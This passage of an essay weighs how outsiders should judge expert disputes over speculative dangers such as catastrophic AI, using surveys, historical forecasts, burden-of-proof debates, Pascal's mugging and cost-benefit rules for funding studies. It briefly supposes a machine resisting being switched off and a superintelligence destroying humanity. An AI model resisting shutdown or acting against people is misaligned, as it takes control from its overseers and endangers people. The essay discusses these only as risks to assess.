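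From these averages and the spread of the answers, being a safety researcher has a correlation of about −0.42 with agreeing that the risks are overstated. Suppose it has a correlation of 0.5 with knowing "instrumental convergence", which is a guess. Then the difference between the professions would by itself produce a correlation of

−0.42 × 0.5 = −0.21

even if knowing the term changed nobody's mind. To rule this out, one would want to see the same pattern among academics alone.

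Field also ran an experiment that tested more directly whether knowledge brings concern. He randomly assigned respondents to read a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, by Bill Joy, or by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who describes a dramatic near future, or an ordinary news article about AI. If knowledge brings concern, the first three should have raised it more than the news article. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to distinguish from chance, and the passages had similar effects. This counts against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the argument, though the reading took only a few minutes and only 87 people got that far in the survey.

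The AAAI panel had also reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and stayed sceptical. Still, some people probably become concerned because they study the subject, while others study it because they are already concerned, and the survey doesn't show how many there are of each. A better test would give a full course on the subject to a randomly chosen half of a group of undecided researchers, then ask the whole group for their views again a year later.

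Field argues more convincingly that skill at building AI is not expertise in its dangers. The same point also limits how far to trust those who believe in the dangers. The most concerned people in his survey were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, and knowing the safety literature does not make anyone good at forecasting. His respondents may also be unusual, since only about one in ten of the 1,090 people he wrote to answered.

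### A disagreement about history

One reason why reading changes so few minds may be that the two sides disagree about something the readings don't discuss. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is largely about the history of technology. They divide the experts into "transformationalists" and "skeptics", and find that each side depends on answers to three questions that no experiment has settled:

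- Can a machine be intelligent at all, and would anyone be able to tell?
- How far ahead can people sensibly predict technology?
- Will innovation speed up, stay steady or slow down?

In the 1900s the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output doubled at regular intervals, and he proposed a general law of acceleration that also covered human thought. He expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A century later Ray Kurzweil drew similar curves back to the beginning of the universe. His critic Theodore Modis answered that growth always levels off in an S-shaped curve. In 2005 Modis fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72% of the population, but it is now about 92% in the United States. Both Kurzweil and Modis assumed that one type of curve describes all of history, and no one can work out which type to use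 from technical knowledge of computers.

Fisher and Severini put the heavier burden of proof on the transformationalists, who need favourable answers to all three questions. They are right that a confident prediction needs more support than a doubt. But they ask too much when they require technology to keep growing exponentially. Progress could slow permanently and still leave machines well ahead of people, if it slowed late enough. Their first question also matters much less in practice now, because AI systems do skilled work whether or not anyone calls them intelligent. And a sceptic who is certain that nothing dramatic will happen is also making a long-range prediction, which needs support too.

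Fisher and Severini's paper supports some of the complaints about the believers. Bostrom used expert surveys to show that human-level AI was likely this century, but about 68% of the respondents to the main survey came from conferences its organisers had run. People who attend such conferences, or who answer questions about advanced AI, probably take the idea seriously already. Fisher and Severini also blame universities, where historians and social scientists mostly refused to discuss very long-term change. Enthusiasts therefore worked out their own methods and private vocabulary without the criticism that might have improved them, much as Goodstein saw in cold fusion.

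They recommend consulting more historians, philosophers and political theorists. These people should face the same test as the chemists. A historian of technology may know how often trends have lasted as long as their admirers expected, but has no special insight into whether a particular machine will resist being switched off.

### Signs an outsider can check

People without technical training can still check whether anyone outside a group has repeated its work. Rossi's tests, for example, looked much less impressive to anyone who noticed that he had handled the fuel himself. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes eight rules for safety researchers, including publishing data and failures, matching the strength of each claim to the evidence, and having at least one independent and hostile team try to reproduce any major result. In a pilot study of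 ten papers on AI alignment, he found that nine discussed their own limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim.

Ten papers is a small sample, and the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. Navaie graded all ten himself, so his finding still needs the kind of check he recommends. His rules suit experiments better than forecasts, since nobody can replicate a prediction about 2040.

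An outsider assessing forecasts can check whether they include dates and probabilities. *how much should the ideal person*, a blog post about false alarms, recommends collecting many predictions from a person or movement and scoring them together, because a single danger given a 1% chance proves nothing by failing to appear. Someone who has never given a probability can't earn a good score this way, and neither can an expert whose reassurances never had a date.

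Other signs take only some careful reading:

- *The critic names the step that fails.* The neuroscientists said what a wiring diagram leaves out, while the AAAI panel reported only "overall skepticism".
- *The critic answers the current version of the argument.* Smalley's point about fingers did not touch a machine that had none.
- *Believers can explain the claim without their own vocabulary.* Half of Field's respondents accepted the idea behind "instrumental convergence", so the term may be keeping more people out than the argument does.
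- *Supporters reached the conclusion separately.* Ten people with one funder and one reading list are closer to one witness than to ten.
- *Insiders criticise the group under their own names and keep their jobs.* A promise from funders is encouraging, but a list of critics who later received grants would be better evidence.
- *Someone has spoken against their own interest.* Selman helped to write the AAAI panel's verdict and later described how researchers had moved away from it. Yudkowsky gave up the belief on which he had founded his institute.

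## When an unproven danger deserves attention or action

A reader who has weighed the experts' views carefully may still not know whether a danger is real, and has to decide what to do in the meantime. They could believe the claim, pay someone to study it, or act on it, and each needs a different amount of support. Belief should depend only on the evidence, because a danger does not become more likely by being large. Whether the danger is worth studying also depends on its size, the cost of the study, and the chance that the study would find anything out. Action usually costs far more than study and can also do harm.

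People on both sides of the early disputes failed to distinguish these responses. Smalley argued that assemblers were impossible, while Drexler asked for a review of whether they were possible. Someone could have agreed with Smalley and still wanted the review. Yudkowsky made the opposite mistake when he went straight from believing that nanotechnology would probably destroy humanity to trying to build a superintelligence first.

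### The case for a low bar

In his 1970 paper on the future of computers, Good proposed an association for dealing with the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine. Even if the chance of having one soon was small, he wrote in a passage Muehlhauser quotes, the repercussions would be so enormous that it was "not too early to entertain the possibility". He hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. Good himself thought such a machine more likely than not before 2001, so he was offering this argument to people who disagreed with him. They could have accepted his proposal with little sacrifice, since an association costs little to run.

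Bostrom's example was the first atomic bomb. Before the test in July 1945, some physicists wondered whether the explosion might start a chain of nuclear reactions in the air and burn up the whole atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, who thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance. Bostrom calls this the first existential risk that people created, although it turned out to be physically impossible. In his view, a danger is a risk if the best estimate at the time gives it some probability, because people can decide only on the basis of what they know. It has to be the best estimate, since otherwise any badly informed fear of extinction could count as an existential risk.

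The physicists responded with calculations. In a 1946 report, three of them compared the energy that burning nitrogen would release with the energy it would lose as radiation. They exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure, and the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. They nevertheless called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

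This example is favourable to Bostrom because the calculation took little work, physicists already understood the relevant forces well, and the army could have cancelled the test if the answer had been bad. Nobody in 1970 could have calculated anything comparable about an ultraintelligent machine.

The title of Price (2023), *Big Bang, Low Bar*, is a slogan for the idea that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price was answering a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Following the philosopher Heather Douglas, he points out that an emergency room examines many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse than an unnecessary examination. A criminal court does the reverse and lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent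 ones. The burden of proof should be unequal when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before the launch in January 1986, engineers argued for hours that the seals on its booster rockets might fail in freezing weather. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers the physicist Richard Feynman asked estimated it at about 1 in 100.

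For AI that might threaten the whole species, Price suggests a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk of 1 in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight. This is a reasonable bar for paying attention, but using it as a bar for action would stop almost every powerful new technology, since nobody could show that any of them was that safe. The *Challenger* engineers had advantages that most people who warn about AI lack, because they had designed the part, could say how it would fail, and were asking only for a delay.

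### Nordmann's objection

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought that even discussing an unproven danger could give it too much attention. His *If and Then* (2007) attacks "speculative ethics", meaning moral debate about technologies that may never exist. Most of his examples concern human enhancement, but he also includes molecular manufacturing and machine intelligence.

Nordmann first objects to conditional claims such as the claim that if molecular manufacturing arrives within 20 to 50 years, then we need to prepare for an age of global abundance. The first half describes something that might happen, but the second half presents it as needing attention now. People end up discussing how to reorganise the economy, though nobody has shown that the machines can be built. His most extreme example starts with the fair point that if we could conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding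 the treatment amounted to murder. But this can turn into the claim that anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

Trend lines make the jump easier. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words through a computer. The devices had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 about four years later, and the minutes suggested they might match natural speech by 2020. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that produced 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation, so the forecast was too optimistic but not ridiculous. However, the implants detected attempts to speak, so Nordmann was right to insist that controlling a device by effort is very different from having it read one's thoughts.

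Nordmann also accuses Bostrom of reversing the burden of proof. Bostrom had written in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI "is making a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", so it was important to consider the alternative. Nordmann compares this to creationists who want equal treatment because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution. Bostrom's claim looks much more plausible now than it did in 2007, but Nordmann's logical point still holds, because nobody had shown that assemblers were impossible either. Still, Nordmann responded as though Bostrom had asked people to believe that human-level AI would arrive by 2050, when he had only asked them to consider the possibility.

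Nordmann offers the response to climate change as a better model. People first satisfied themselves that the warming was real or at least highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it, rather than starting with the ethics of living under water.

His second complaint is that moral concern is scarce and speculation wastes it. While ethicists discussed machines that read minds, doctors were already treating tremors and depression with electrodes deep in the brain, and switching these on or off could immediately change a patient's mood. He also argues that we cannot intelligibly imagine ourselves as improved beings, but this does little to counter warnings of extinction, which is easy enough to imagine.

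Nordmann accepts the use of strange scenarios. He says philosophers have always used them and learned from them without believing them. To avoid judging which futures are plausible, he would question the visions already used to justify funded research. In 2007 this test would have excluded nearly all discussion of superintelligence. Superintelligence passes today because the largest AI companies openly try to build machines more capable than people, but anyone who waited for it to pass lost almost twenty years of preparation.

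### Roache's reply and the rejoinder

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that the worry about speculation was a distraction. If ethicists discussed only what was likely or already happening, she argued, science would advance without ethical guidance, and ethicists could not take on some of their most important projects. People's sense of what is likely also depends partly on what they want and what is familiar to them, so a rule against unlikely scenarios would be less neutral than it sounds. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, an unlikely outcome is already worth preparing for if it would be bad enough. In her view, ethicists and scientists should concentrate on whatever would do the most good, whether or not it is speculative.

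Supporters of speculative ethics had said that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being caught unprepared. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Arie Rip (2009) replied that this overlooks what else ethicists could do with their time. An ethicist who spent a year on mind-reading machines could not spend it on remote patient monitoring, for instance, which had received relatively little attention although it was about to change how people dealt with their doctors. Nordmann and Rip also thought that ethicists who debated the wildest predictions made them seem more credible, and that fear of imaginary nanotechnology could damage the reputation of real nanotechnology.

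The two sides are closer than their language suggests. A person who wants to do the most good has to count opportunity costs, so Roache's principle already includes the rejoinder. Nordmann and Rip wanted "reality checks" on predictions, which would mean studying whether the predictions were plausible. The remaining disagreement is a practical one about how much good another year of work on each subject would do, and neither side measured that.

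### A rule for deciding

A simple rule shows what such a measurement would need. Paying for a study is worthwhile when

p·r·L > c

Here p is the chance that the danger is real, r is the share of the danger that the study could remove, L is the size of the loss and c is the cost of the study. A study doesn't reduce the danger by itself, so r has to include the chance that someone acts on the results. The figures below are invented and assume that each study costs $5 million.

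| | p | r | L | p·r·L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative danger that researchers know how to study | 0.1% | 1% | $10 trillion | $100 million |
| The same danger, if nobody knows where to start | 0.1% | 0.001% | $10 trillion | $100,000 |
| Familiar present problem | 100% | 5% | $10 billion | $500 million |

The first study is worth twenty times its cost even though the danger is probably unreal, while the second is a waste of money for a danger of the same probability and size. People arguing about speculative risks usually concentrate on p and L, but r can matter just as much. In the case of the burning atmosphere, r was high. For superintelligence in 1970 it was very low, but Good's proposal was still sensible because c was tiny.

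The third row expresses Nordmann and Rip's objection in numbers. The first study passes the test, but if there is money for only one study, it should go to the familiar problem. That could change after a few rounds of funding, because the first studies of a neglected subject often find the easy results.

The rule can also be turned round to find the lowest probability that justifies spending. In the first row,

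p > c / (r·L) = $5 million / (1% × $10 trillion) = 1 in 20,000

Now suppose that a drastic measure, such as banning a technology, would cost $1 trillion and remove half the danger. The same calculation gives

p > $1 trillion / (50% × $10 trillion) = 20%

So a person who puts the danger at 1% should pay for the study and oppose the ban. Someone told only that this person "takes the risk seriously" could easily guess both positions wrong.

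Critics can reply that nobody knows p. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) distinguishes risk from uncertainty in estimates of AI catastrophe. Risk usually means that the odds are known, as in roulette, and uncertainty that they aren't, as in predicting a new technology. Price answers that rough and disputed probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is itself a choice. The threshold of 1 in 20,000 makes this easier to accept, because estimates of 1% and 3% are both well above it. But it doesn't help someone who cannot say whether p is nearer to one in a hundred or one in a billion.

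### When the loss is vast

The rule starts to misbehave when L includes everyone who might ever live. The philosopher David Thorstad quotes a blogger's calculation in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025). The blogger starts from a figure of 10⁵² happy future people and gives it a 0.01% chance of being right. Reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would then be worth

10⁵² × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10²⁸ lives

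That is more than a billion billion times the number of people now alive. Almost any activity, even writing a poem about extinction, might lower the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ or raise it by as much, and nobody could tell which. With L this large, the rule will justify nearly every proposal and its opposite.

Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name that Yudkowsky coined in a 2007 blog post and Bostrom later used as the title of a paper. Pascal's wager holds that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. A Pascalian mugger exploits this reasoning by claiming stakes so large that even a tiny chance the claim is true seems to outweigh everything else. There are several proposals for resisting the mugger's argument.

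One way to decide whether an unproven danger deserves attention is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. The Marquis de Condorcet suggested about 1 in 100,000, the mathematician Émile Borel 1 in a million and, more recently, the philosopher Bradley Monton 5 in 10¹⁶. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that work on existential risk can meet such a cut-off. People wear a helmet to cycle 35 miles, which carries a risk of death of about 1 in a million, and this isn't considered fanatical. Greaves and MacAskill think that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe.

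A cut-off gives different answers depending on how one divides the spending. If the benefit is proportional, a $1,000 donation has a 1 in 10¹¹ chance of making the difference. Borel would ignore it and each of the other 999,999 donations that make up the billion, but would count the billion as a whole.

Chappell, a philosopher who supports work on existential risk, prefers to give claims of astronomical stakes a proportionately tiny probability. If a mugger multiplies the promised reward by a thousand, the listener becomes a thousand times more doubtful, so the probability times the stakes (p·L) stays the same. This works well against muggers, but if applied to everything it would also cancel the case for protecting a vast future. Chappell therefore exempts existential risk because he considers it much more credible than a mugger's story. Whether the discount applies then depends on a judgement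 of credibility that can't be derived from the formula.

Price would look at the expertise of the people raising the alarm. He adds that the objection hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities experts give are far from tiny. This is the simplest answer, and it is a good one as long as that remains true of the probabilities. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone now alive can justify studying it without counting 10⁵² future people. Karnofsky's cluster thinking would give similar protection, since it limits how far any single calculation can move a decision.

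### Who has to justify a probability

Thorstad thinks many believers avoid arguing for their claims by using what he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit". When a critic says that a claim about the future is implausible and poorly supported, the believer replies that even a 1% chance of it would be enough.

His main example is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall and stay very low. The value of preventing a catastrophe now depends heavily on whether this is true. If the risk were 20% in every century, humanity could expect to survive only about four more centuries, so preventing one catastrophe would gain little time. If the risk fell to 1 in 100,000 per century, the expected future would be about ten million years.

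Thorstad has three objections to the gambit. First, anyone can invent a high-stakes possibility. He offers the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols, and says he would happily give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Second, there are countless detailed stories about the far future, and most contradict one another, so most must have very low probabilities. A believer has to explain why a favourite story deserves more. Third, each use of the gambit makes the whole case less probable. If the believer makes eight independent claims and asks for 1% on each, the chance that all are true is 10⁻¹⁶, which is below even Monton's cut-off.

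He was replying partly to Chappell (2025). *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* argues from expected value that someone who is 99% sure the stakes are low should still treat them as high on average, if the other 1% involves high enough stakes and nothing equally bad cancels it out. People insure their homes for a similar reason, even though a fire is unlikely. Thorstad had argued in an earlier paper that the time of perils hypothesis was "probably false". Chappell answered that a critic has to show that it is vanishingly unlikely.

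In the discussion under Thorstad's post, Chappell complained that Thorstad had misread him, since he had used 1% to illustrate the logic and had not tried to prove the figure. He also denied that believers carry a special burden of proof. He argued that reasonable people start with different views of what is plausible and neither side can treat its own as the default, so whoever wants to change the other's mind has to offer an argument. In *X-Risk Agnosticism*, Chappell says that someone might persuade him to lower his estimate of doom from 1% to 0.1%, but he can hardly imagine what would persuade him that existential risk as a whole was nothing to worry about.

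Chappell's logic is sound but, as Thorstad says, it does not establish the 1%. A reader, David Mathers, made the best argument in the exchange. He said the two stories should be treated differently because people generally want to avoid extinction and will probably keep trying to, whereas nobody is working towards a future of compulsory carols. That is the sort of evidence Thorstad had asked for, though it falls well short of showing that the risk will drop ten-thousandfold.

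Another reader, commenting on Chappell's post, tried to show that optimists were the overconfident ones, because a very long future seemed to require absurdly small risks in later centuries. The reader then worked through the mathematics and withdrew the objection. Suppose that the risk in century N, for people who get that far, is only 1/N. The chance of surviving through century N is then also about 1/N, and the chance of dying out in that particular century is about 1/N². A future that lasts N centuries is worth at least N units, so each century contributes about

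N × 1/N² = 1/N

to the expected value. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the expected future is enormous even though no single century is implausibly safe. But humanity would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting a thousand centuries, and most of the value comes from outcomes even less likely than that. Anyone who distrusts Pascal's mugging should distrust this sum for the same reason.

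The burden of proof also depends on what the person making the claim wants. A philosopher who reports a 1% estimate doesn't have to prove it. Someone who asks for public money should give the public reasons for the estimate, and someone who wants to ban a technology should give better reasons. A scientist who tells the public there is nothing to fear also needs support for that claim, which the AAAI panel did not provide in 2009.

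### Mistakes in both directions

Bostrom stresses that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. The main reason to respond to possible dangers on weak evidence is therefore to avoid false negatives, real dangers that people dismiss. But some false positives also do considerable harm.

The least harmful false positive is a study that finds no danger. It takes money and a few people's time, and it may still be useful, as the calculations about the atmosphere were. Public alarm does more harm, as it did to the Houston schoolchildren who feared nanobots. Each false alarm can also make people less willing to listen to the next warning, and a field that gets a bad name may fall into a reputation trap.

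The worst false positives come from actions that create a new danger. Suppose that a plan would remove a share s of some catastrophe but has a chance q of causing another one just as large, and that it costs C. It is worthwhile only if

p·s·L − q·L > C

When L is vast, C hardly matters and L cancels out, so the condition is roughly p·s > q. The size of the catastrophe then no longer affects whether to go ahead. This condition applies to Yudkowsky's original plan. If nanotechnology had a 10% chance of destroying humanity, and an early superintelligence would have halved that, the plan would have removed 5 percentage points of risk. But it would have increased the total risk if the superintelligence itself had more than a 5% chance of destroying humanity, and he later concluded that it might well have killed everyone.

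Cheap and reversible measures avoid much of this problem. In their July 2026 statement, the AI company employees asked for such a measure, the means to slow development later. If the danger is not real, the country will have paid for some equipment and expertise that it never uses. Actually slowing development would mean far greater losses, including any delay to medicines and other benefits, so it would need much stronger evidence.
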